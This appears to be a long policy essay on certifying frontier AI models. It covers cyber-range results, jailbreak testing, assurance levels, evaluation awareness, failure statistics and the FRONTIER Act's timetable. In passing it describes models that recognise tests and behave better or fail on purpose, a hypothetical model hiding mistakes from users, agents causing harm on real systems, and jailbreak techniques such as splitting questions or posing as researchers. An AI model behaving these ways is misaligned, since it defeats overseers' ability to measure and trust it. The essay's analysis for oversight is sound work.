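On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, the most secure simulated company network it has built. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had planted a weak path for models to find in earlier networks, but not in Zero Energy. It wanted to see whether a model could discover and exploit a way in by itself (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

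| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

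Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into this network. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5% of the time. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, since all twelve were against the same one.

The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error let the model start with extra access. Criminals often start with some access too, such as an employee's stolen password, so the result is still alarming. But the success rate was measured with that extra access, and an attacker starting with less might do worse.

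If Boyd's team made a similar mistake, it should correct the setup and repeat the runs. Twelve more runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, at the median cost, would total about $2,000, much less than a specialist's weekly salary. Building the network is the expensive part. Zero Energy is already too easy to show whether another model is stronger than GPT-6.2 Astra, because both would succeed every time.

The institute concluded that both models' results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber capability. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy is more relevant to the second ability than to the first.

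GPT-6 Astra had more mixed results on a different test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes challenges on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of those labelled "Elite". Because it did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, the labels may not be a very good guide to what a model finds difficult. A certifier's findings would also have depended heavily on which test it ran, since the model never failed on Zero Energy but solved none of the Elite challenges.

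A certification law would also require different timing. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, OpenAI launched the model later that month, and the institute's results became public about two weeks after the launch. A certifier would have to reach its finding before the launch, and would also have to assess the model's safeguards. The institute had switched these off, so its results do not show how much help an ordinary customer could get.

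### Attacking the safeguards

Boyd's team now switches Heron's filter back on and tries to defeat it. The testers might split a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces, pretend to be vaccine researchers, or have another model write thousands of variations. A jailbreak is a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this improvement, an attacker who tried ten of these requests would succeed at least once about three times in five, if each had an independent 8.5% chance of success. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI also monitors conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

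An average can also hide the most dangerous kind of failure, a universal jailbreak, which works for almost any request. Suppose Heron refuses 99% of the attacks in Boyd's test set, and the remaining 1% all use the same trick. Once someone posts that trick online, the filter is nearly useless until Larkfield fixes it. Boyd should therefore report both the share of attacks that failed and how many hours skilled attackers needed to find a universal jailbreak.

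The team has to test the other safeguards together with the filter. Attacks from ordinary accounts would show how quickly Larkfield notices them and whether banned testers can come back.

### Examining the company and writing the finding

Some of Boyd's specialists assess Larkfield's security, which they can do without talking to Heron. They check which employees can copy the weights, look for old accounts that still work, and pay security experts to try to break in. Zero Energy has made this work more urgent. If a model can break into a hardened network for $168, Larkfield's defences need to hold up against models as well as people.

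Others examine how Larkfield makes decisions. They can choose several past releases and compare the company's written rules with its release checklists, emails and what employees remember. If the rules required a biology test before each release, and Larkfield twice ran it a week late, Boyd has learned something that experiments on Heron could not show. The team should interview junior engineers as well as executives, because the engineers are more likely to know which safety checks people skip when a deadline is close.

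The finding then has to identify the version and safeguards Boyd tested, describe the methods and results, and list what the team could not examine. It should also explain how Boyd reached a verdict from the results. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text, while the public might get a version without trade secrets or jailbreak instructions.

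Audit conclusions need careful wording. Brundage and colleagues give an example of what a short audit might conclude: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This describes only what one team found in three weeks, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the system can't assist with such attacks.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), that make such differences clearer. An auditor at a low level relies on what the company says, while one at a high level collects nearly all the evidence directly. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and they made their estimates of readiness in January 2026.

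| Level | Access | Time | Confidence | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Can find glaring problems in one system, but not deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access; safety cases, logs, records of decisions, and interviews across the company | Months at least | Can find negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
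| AAL-3, high | White-box access to every model; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Can find most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Access to hardware as well, with surprise inspections by independent teams | Continuous | Can find deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

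The dates for the top two levels, which were not yet feasible, assumed that large investments would begin soon.

Boyd's four weeks are enough for AAL-1, and so are the 30 days in Hassabis's proposal. AAL-2 takes months, so a certifier that first saw Larkfield's documents when Heron was finished could not reach AAL-2 without delaying the release. To avoid the delay, Boyd could study Larkfield's security and decision-making throughout the year, then spend the last few weeks testing Heron. The law would have to give Boyd access to Larkfield long before there was a model to certify.

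AAL-2 would also help Boyd check that customers get the version it tested. At this level, auditors build a statistical signature of the tested model and check whether the public version matches it. They can do this by sending both versions the same prompts many times and comparing how often each answer appears. This is useful when Larkfield won't let them compute a hash on its servers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

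Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and has let METR review several of them. For its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR received an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. Two reviews from the autumn used quite different amounts of evidence.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend, was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but did neither.

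Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

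A certifier could use this review to justify either verdict, depending on the standard the law set. Anthropic would get its certificate if the law allowed release whenever the certifier's best guess was that the risk was low. If Anthropic had to prove that the risk was low, the certifier would refuse, even though it agreed that the risk was probably low. The second rule seems better suited to catastrophic risks, especially when the main reassurance is that a model isn't very capable, since that may not be true of the next model.

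METR had far more access, including extensive non-public data, when it reviewed another part of the same document in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A reader with only Anthropic's public report would have found that objection harder to raise.

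Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review too, but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected important findings. That is reasonable for a voluntary review. A certifier should have to keep real secrets confidential, but the company should not be able to veto the finding, and a regulator should see everything.

### A failed attempt is weak evidence

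GPT-6.2 Astra proved that it could break into Zero Energy by doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't rule out the same ability, because someone with better instructions, better tools or more patience might have got it to succeed.

The number of attempts matters even when the method stays the same. If Heron could complete a dangerous task 5% of the time, a team that tried ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who tried a hundred times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

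Test results also depend on the computing budget. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024 for models limited to 2.5 million tokens. With a larger budget, the same models might complete longer tasks. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling every 8 months, so a certifier's assumptions about what models can do may go out of date quickly.

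Boyd can get closer to measuring Heron's real limit by raising the token budget in steps. If Heron solves 10% of the hacking tasks with 1 million tokens, 20% with 10 million and 30% with 100 million, it probably hasn't reached its limit, and Boyd should assume in the finding that a determined user could do better. If the results stay at 10%, Boyd can be more confident that Heron is near its limit. The team can also fine-tune Heron on similar tasks, which may bring out abilities that instructions alone don't.

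Even then, after the release, people will invent methods that Boyd didn't have. The law could therefore require a safety margin. For example, Heron might need the safeguards for a dangerous capability if it completed most of the steps in the relevant test, even if it never completed them all.

### When a model recognises the test

Testers assume that a model behaves in the test as it would in real use. That assumption fails if the model can tell that it is being tested. Test conversations often contain clues such as strangely neat files, fictional company names, or an unusually convenient chance to do something wrong.

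In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They asked models to estimate how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from both, was to come from a test. For a random pair of one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the test the higher estimate 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

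A system's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on the results. Suppose Heron hides a mistake from its user in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and never hides a mistake in those. In 1,000 trials, Boyd would expect to see about 2 cases, when the true rate would produce 10. In 100 trials, Boyd would probably see none.

This problem has already affected outside reviews. PulseAugur, a site with machine-written summaries, reports that one of METR's disagreements with Anthropic over Claude Opus 4.6 was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR still concluded that the risk of sabotage was low. An assessor with this concern has to rely more on other evidence, such as limits on the harm the model could do even if it were misaligned.

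Evaluation awareness casts much less doubt on a successful hacking test, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. Boyd can trust a result like the one from Zero Energy even if the model knew it was in a simulation. A low score is more doubtful, since a model might fail on purpose, and so is a record of perfect behaviour.

Boyd can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations, with users' private details removed. The testers can also read Heron's reasoning for remarks about being tested, though Heron might recognise a test without writing anything down. With white-box access, they can find and weaken the internal patterns that appear when a model recognises a test. When Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Under AAL-1, Boyd would not have the access to repeat that experiment.

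A model can also make the opposite mistake. In the four incidents with the misconfigured environment, Claude's instructions wrongly described real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Boyd should also test what Heron does when its instructions describe a simulation but the evidence suggests that other people's computers are at risk.

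### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Some failures are too rare for a test to find, even if the testers use good methods and the model doesn't recognise the test. Say Boyd samples 10,000 conversations that represent how people will use Heron, and finds no serious failures.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

To get a limit at 95% confidence, Boyd looks for the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *pn* has to be about 3, and the limit is:

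p ≈ 3 / n

With 10,000 trials, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If people had 100 million conversations with Heron every day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 30,000 at that level of confidence.

Ruling out rarer failures takes many more trials. To show with the same confidence that Heron failed no more than 100 times a day, or once in a million conversations, Boyd would need 3 million trials without a failure. A machine could run them, but a person or program also has to recognise the failures. If a program checks the answers and misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, and 10,000 trials with no detected failures would be consistent with 60,000 failures a day.

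Boyd could do better by concentrating on conversations where a failure is likely. If serious medical errors happened only when people asked about urgent symptoms, and these made up 1% of conversations, the team could take all 10,000 trials from that group. If the trials found no errors, the upper limit would be about 300 errors a day (3 in 10,000 of 1 million conversations). But this assumes that errors happen only in that group, and a question about a recipe could also lead to a dangerous answer about an allergy.

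Anthropic's search for its security incidents shows how easy it is to miss rare events. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. If each appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 20% chance of including at least one of them. The scan also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used a scan to select 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

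The 3 / *n* rule doesn't help with deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose questions at random and will keep using a jailbreak that works. If one phrase defeated Heron's filter every time, 10,000 ordinary conversations might never contain it, but a thousand attackers could copy it from a website on the same day. Boyd therefore also needs the jailbreak tests, and monitoring after the release to catch what both kinds of test miss.

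### How often certifiers would be wrong

Certifiers will pass some unsafe models and fail some safe ones. Nobody knows how often, but a hypothetical example shows how to estimate the results. Suppose developers submit 20 models in a year, 2 of them unsafe, and the tests catch 80% of unsafe models but wrongly fail 10% of safe ones. On average, certifiers would fail 1.8 safe models and 1.6 unsafe ones that year, and pass 0.4 unsafe ones.

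| | Unsafe models | Safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Refused | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Certified | 0.4 | 16.2 | 16.6 |

On average, 0.4 of the 16.6 certified models, or 2.4%, would be unsafe. Without tests, 10% of released models would be unsafe, so certification would remove most of the danger. But 1.8 of the 3.4 refusals, or 53%, would be mistakes, because safe models are so much more common that even a small error rate produces more wrong refusals than right ones.

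These shares depend heavily on how many of the models are unsafe. If 10 of the 20 were unsafe, about 89% of the tests' refusals would be correct, but 18% of certified models would be unsafe. A regulator therefore can't judge certifiers just by how many of their refusals are mistaken.

Developers will ask to retest systems that fail, and the rule for retests matters about as much as the quality of the tests. The next table assumes that the developer changes nothing between tests and that errors are independent from one test to the next.

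| Rule | Certified models that are unsafe | Refusals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 2.4% | 53% |
| A refused model may try once more | 3.9% | 12% |
| Every model must pass two tests | 0.5% | 64% |

Letting any model that fails take the test again means that nearly all the safe models pass, but so do almost twice as many unsafe ones. Requiring two passes lets through fewer unsafe models but rejects more safe ones. In practice the second test would change the results less than the table suggests, because two teams that use similar methods will often make the same mistake. It would be better to use the second test to investigate why Heron failed the first. If Boyd refused it because of a jailbreak, another team could check whether that jailbreak really produced dangerous instructions or only convincing nonsense.

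A regulator could also measure the error rates directly by planting faults in some models, mixing those models with ordinary ones, and counting how many of the faults certifiers found. The planted faults would have to vary and stay secret, or certifiers would learn to look only for those. If a team missed four out of ten, the regulator would know that the 80% in this example was too optimistic.

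## Issuing, limiting and renewing the certificate

After four weeks with Heron, Boyd's team has confirmed the one-in-fifty flaw in the biological-weapons filter. The team has found no serious problem with the hospital system, whose 20,000 users all log in under their own names. If the law allowed only a single yes or no covering every use, Boyd would have to either let 20 million people use a model with a known flaw or keep a useful tool out of 40 hospitals.

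A certifier needs at least four possible decisions:

- Approve the system as Larkfield submitted it.
- Approve it with limits on its users, features or safeguards.
- Delay the decision while Larkfield fixes a specific problem, then repeat only the tests that the fix affects.
- Refuse, so that Larkfield has to make a new application.

Boyd could approve the hospital system and delay the public app until the filter works. It could also approve the app on condition that Heron answers no advanced biology questions, that customers can't fine-tune it, or that Larkfield checks the identity of new users. Emergency orders under the House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act could likewise restrict a model only for particular people, uses or channels of access.

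Drug regulators have attached limits to approvals for decades. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide, which had caused many birth defects around 1960, for a complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests.

Limits also make it easier for a certifier to be strict, because an official whose only alternative to approving a popular product is to ban it will face heavy pressure to approve it. But somebody has to be able to check that the company keeps to the limits. Boyd can easily check a cap of 100,000 users, but Larkfield could interpret a ban on "irresponsible use" however it liked.

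### Releasing in stages

Boyd can also cap the number of users at first and raise the cap as evidence comes in. Suppose each user asks ten questions a day, and consider again the one-in-a-million medical error, which is too rare for Boyd's tests to find.

| Stage | Users | Length | Answers | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 | 2 weeks | 2.8 million | About 3 |
| Second | 400,000 | 4 weeks | 112 million | 112 |
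| Full release | 20 million | Each day | 200 million | 200 a day |

Without stages, Heron would make this error about 2,800 times in its first two weeks. In the first stage, it would make the error about three times on average, with a 94% chance of making it at least once. If Larkfield's monitoring catches one error in ten, it has only a 24% chance of catching any in the first stage, but it would catch about 11 in the second.

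OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on its own for long periods. That use exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

Boyd should set the conditions for moving to the next stage, or back to the previous one, before the first stage begins. Otherwise Larkfield will argue about them while millions of subscribers wait. Boyd should also read the monitoring data directly, since a company that has to report its own failures has a reason not to look for them.

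Staged release is much less effective against deliberate misuse. Attackers can wait for the full release, and even a group of 20,000 strangers could include someone who wants to make a pathogen. Larkfield should therefore limit the first stage for a model like Heron to people whose identity it has checked.

### Deadlines in drug law

A certifier without a deadline could keep a safe model off the market by never finishing its review. A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the certifier misses it, and US drug law has tried two such rules.

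Under the 1938 act, a drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The American company that wanted to sell thalidomide applied in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was too thin and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it, the 60 days started again. She still had not approved the drug when reports of birth defects arrived from Europe.

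Thalidomide would have been approved automatically in the United States if one reviewer had not kept restarting the FDA's review deadline. The 1962 law ended automatic approval, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline.

### OpenAI's June blueprint

OpenAI has proposed something close to the 1938 rule for AI, but without the regulator's power to object. Its blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

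If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The whole requirement would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. In the same week, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that OpenAI's chief executive was urging lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals and fund testing by the Commerce Department.

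Under this plan, CAISI could tell Larkfield to fix Heron's filter, and Larkfield could publish that advice on 1 June and release Heron the same day without fixing it. The publicity would still have some effect, since few companies would want to announce that they had ignored a warning about biological weapons. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that let the deadline pass might lose government customers.

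In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) argues that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI can keep up. She accepts that disclosure and liability may be enough for most of the framework, but neither can undo a catastrophe. She would match CAISI's funding to its workload, or replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

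The blueprint asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan also warns that if Congress did so before CAISI had working methods, nothing would yet replace those laws.

Automatic permission would also make political interference easier. CAISI's staff now answer informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An official there could help a friendly company just by giving the testers other work until the deadline passed.

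### What OpenAI changed in September

OpenAI became more favourable to regulation over the summer. In late July, after two of the company's agents went rogue, Altman said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). On 9 September, the company's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

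OpenAI's text mentions an alignment-evaluation gate only as the company's own practice, introduced for its Astra model before more of its staff could use the model. It doesn't ask Congress to mandate such gates, but some coverage made it sound like a call for certification. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the company's requests. For the design of a federal law, Lehane refers readers to the June blueprint.

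| | June blueprint | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Can the government block a release? | No | Doesn't say; endorses the blueprint |
| Misaligned behaviour | Developers evaluate it, and outside assessors review their monitoring | The law should also make developers monitor it and demonstrate effective safeguards |
| Break-ins during development or testing | Incident reports cover deployed models | The developer should promptly notify the organisation affected |
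| Slowing down | Democratic processes should decide the pace | Governments should set shared standards for when to slow or stop |
| State laws | Congress should override those on the same risks | States should keep acting until Congress does; OpenAI backs four more California bills |

Demonstrating effective safeguards could amount to certification if a developer had to do it before release and someone could reject the evidence. The September text does not specify either condition.

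On 15 September Lehane endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this OpenAI's first support for a federal mandate for outside assessment. The June blueprint had already included a call for yearly audits, so the new part was the support for a particular bill. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman had promised to slow AI down without waiting for Congress, a promise OpenAI can change at any time.

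### When the certifier runs late

Suppose certifiers receive 170 models a year but have the staff to examine only 120. A tenth of the models are unsafe, and the tests catch 80% of those. If unexamined models were approved by default, about seven unsafe models would reach the public: two that passed the tests and five that nobody tested. With enough staff to examine all 170, the total would be about three.

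Refusal by default would keep out the five untested unsafe models, along with 45 safe ones. The queue would also grow by 50 models a year. A new applicant would wait about five months after the first year, and about ten months after the second.

Treating silence as approval rewards Larkfield for answering Boyd's questions slowly, while treating it as refusal lets Boyd avoid a hard decision by leaving it unfinished, since nobody will blame Boyd for an accident with a model it never approved. The clock should therefore start only when Boyd has all the documents and access it needs, and stop whenever Boyd is waiting for Larkfield.

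For catastrophic risks, refusal by default is the better rule, because Larkfield can recover from a few weeks of lost sales. The law could allow one short extension, with published reasons, and then require a second team to take over the case at the first certifier's expense. Systems that need a certificate only because of their reach are less dangerous, so their developers could begin a small first stage of deployment while they wait.

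### What ends a certificate

Heron can become more dangerous even if Larkfield never changes it, because attackers keep inventing jailbreaks and building better tools around the model. A certificate therefore needs an expiry date. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation proposes one year, which seems long. Under EU rules, OpenAI already commits to considering at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

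A fixed expiry date could shut down a hospital's AI system only because the certifier was too busy to process the renewal. Under US administrative law, if the holder of a federal licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the licence stays valid until the agency decides. Approval by default is more reasonable for a renewal than for a new model, since the certifier has already examined the system and has months of data on its use.

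Other events should trigger a review before the expiry date:

- After a serious incident, such as the theft of Heron's weights, the certifier should be able to suspend all or part of the certificate while it investigates.
- A new tool or fine-tuning option can give users abilities that nobody tested, so the review should come before customers get it.
- Publishing the weights removes Larkfield's control over the safeguards, so it needs a separate certificate.
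- If users discover a dangerous capability after launch, Larkfield should report it within days, and the certifier should decide whether the existing safeguards are still enough.

### Which changes need a new review

The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. The Act's examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a feature. The definition is circular, because a company may have to assess a change to find out whether it needs an assessment.

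The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to write more precise criteria. Each large developer would also describe its own process for deciding whether a modification is substantial, so Larkfield would normally make the first judgment about its own product. The definition concerns how a company deploys a model, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers retraining. If Larkfield trained Heron on another month of data and offered it in the same app, the result might count as a new model, but the bill doesn't define "new".

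OpenAI's releases show how much the definition matters. GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. At one such model every two months, OpenAI would release six a year. Companies also make many smaller changes that they don't always announce. Suppose OpenAI changed a tool, a filter or the standing instructions once a week, and a full review took 60 person-weeks, as in the estimate for Boyd's team.

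| Definition | Reviews a year | Specialists needed for this one company |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: new models only | 6 full | 9 |
| Strict: every change | 58 full | 87 |
| Mixed: short reviews of smaller changes | 6 full, 52 short (2 person-weeks each) | 12 |

Under the strict definition, certifiers would have four or five reviews of OpenAI's products open at any time, and each weekly change would have to wait a month. The loose definition would let the company give a certified model full control of a user's computer without telling anyone.

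The mixed approach would work better if the certifier could approve some changes in advance. The FDA does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application. Larkfield and Boyd could agree on a similar plan for routine updates to Heron's filters, and any change outside the plan would need a review. Small changes can also add up, so Larkfield should compare each version with the one Boyd certified, not just with last week's.

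### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

The FRONTIER Act would have a licensed assessor watch each very large developer all year. The example below assumes that Larkfield is big enough to need one, and that the assessor finishes a report on 1 March.

| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The assessor sends its report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary | At least every six months |
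| 15 March | Larkfield tells the assessor what it has fixed or plans to fix | 14 days after it receives the report |
| 22 March | The assessor gives an opinion on whether those fixes are adequate | 7 days after Larkfield's response |
| 31 March | Larkfield files the main findings and the opinion with the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted report | 30 days after it receives the report |
| 1 June | Larkfield releases Heron and publishes its own safety report | No later than the release |
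| 5 August | Larkfield gives Heron a new tool | A new safety report, if the change is substantial |
| 20 August | The assessor concludes that its March finding is no longer valid | None |
| 27 August | The assessor sends a supplemental report | 7 days after that conclusion |
| 1 September | The next regular report is due | Six months after the last |
| 3 September | Larkfield responds to the supplemental report | 7 days after it receives the report |
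| 10 September | The assessor gives another opinion | 7 days after Larkfield's response |
| 17 September | Larkfield files its response and the opinion with the Under Secretary | 21 days after it receives the supplemental report |

Larkfield can release Heron on 1 June even if the opinion of 22 March found its fixes inadequate. It can also offer the new tool throughout August and September. The seven-day limit for a supplemental report starts when the assessor reaches its conclusion, so a slow assessor could take months to reach one without missing a deadline.

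The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency stop order.

Continuous assessment has an advantage over a single test before release, because an assessor who visits throughout the year is more likely to notice that Larkfield's staff have started to skip safety checks. Congress could turn it into certification by barring the release of a new or substantially modified model until the assessor has found its safeguards adequate. The assessor would then have to examine the model itself before each release, and the bill would need to specify what happens if the assessor misses the deadline for an opinion.

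### Models in use before their release

A certification requirement that applies only at release does not cover the months of internal use beforehand, and a strict requirement may lengthen that period. While Larkfield waits for Boyd's decision, its engineers can use Heron to help develop its successor.

The FRONTIER Act would partly cover this period. Licensed assessors would examine internal use as well as releases, and large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless she agreed to another schedule. If Larkfield used Heron in-house for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the Under Secretary would receive about two summaries. OpenAI's blueprint also proposes that outside assessors periodically examine "highly capable internal deployments". Neither proposal would make a company wait before it starts using a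 model internally.

Companies can require a model to pass a check before internal use, as OpenAI did for Astra. They will also sometimes accept expensive delays at this stage. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August OpenAI had its largest reinforcement learning run on hold and introduced new requirements for safe development. But OpenAI decides for itself whether its model passes and when a run can resume.

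Requiring an outside certificate for every internal version would be unworkable, because training produces new versions constantly and engineers have to run them to find out what they can do. The law could let a small team use any version on an isolated network, and require a certificate before the model gets internet access, permission to change the company's code, or a large number of internal users. A certifier that already knew the company's security could examine these permissions in days.

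### Weights that nobody can recall

Usage limits, staged release and expiry dates all depend on Larkfield controlling the computers that run Heron. If Larkfield publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, so Larkfield can't start with a small release. Every copy would also keep working even if Boyd revoked the certificate.

Larkfield would also be unable to see what people did with those copies. Khan notes that a developer can't observe incidents with an openly released model, so most would go unreported despite the reporting duties in OpenAI's blueprint. Lehane argues that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", because most open models compete on cost and control and are not at the frontier. That is a good reason to exempt most open models, but it doesn't justify exempting one that can help someone make a pathogen.

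The FRONTIER Act might require Larkfield to publish a new safety report, but Larkfield could publish it at the same time as the weights, when it would be too late for a warning to help anyone stop the release.

A certification law could instead require developers to offer a frontier model through their own servers for some months before publishing the weights. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Heron has a dangerous ability that Boyd missed, and an 80% chance that six months of monitored use would reveal such an ability. If nothing turned up, the chance would fall to about 1%. Boyd would then repeat the tests with the safeguards removed and with fine-tuning.

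The six-month wait would hurt hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company and researchers who need to study the weights. Larkfield could give some of them supervised access on secure computers in the meantime. Boyd should be able to shorten the wait if a foreign company publishes an equally capable model during that time, because most of the benefit of waiting would disappear.

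## Enforcing the rule

Suppose Boyd refuses to certify the public app, and Larkfield releases it to all 20 million subscribers on 1 June anyway. The law has to make the release cost Larkfield more than it earns from it, and get the app offline before someone exploits the hole in the biological-weapons filter. The law also needs milder tools, because most violations will be late reports or missing records, and a late report should not lead a regulator to switch off a model that 40 hospitals use.

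### Registration and records

Under the House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that operated a frontier model without registering would pay $10,000 a day. A full year of those fines would total $3.65 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 38 minutes. To register, a privately held developer would have to name everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years, so one with an embarrassing investor might prefer to pay the fines. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the developer to register, which is a more serious threat than the fines.

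Very large developers would have to keep each assessment report and its supporting material for at least five years. But the list of violations that lead to a fine omits this duty. It instead includes the neighbouring subsection on state attorneys general, which doesn't require developers to do anything, so the drafters probably cited the wrong subsection. A court could therefore order Larkfield to keep these records but could not fine it under that list for destroying them.

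*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in the June draft. If the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Three of the four kinds of incident would have to be reported even if they caused no harm: a breach of the model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

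### Employees who report violations

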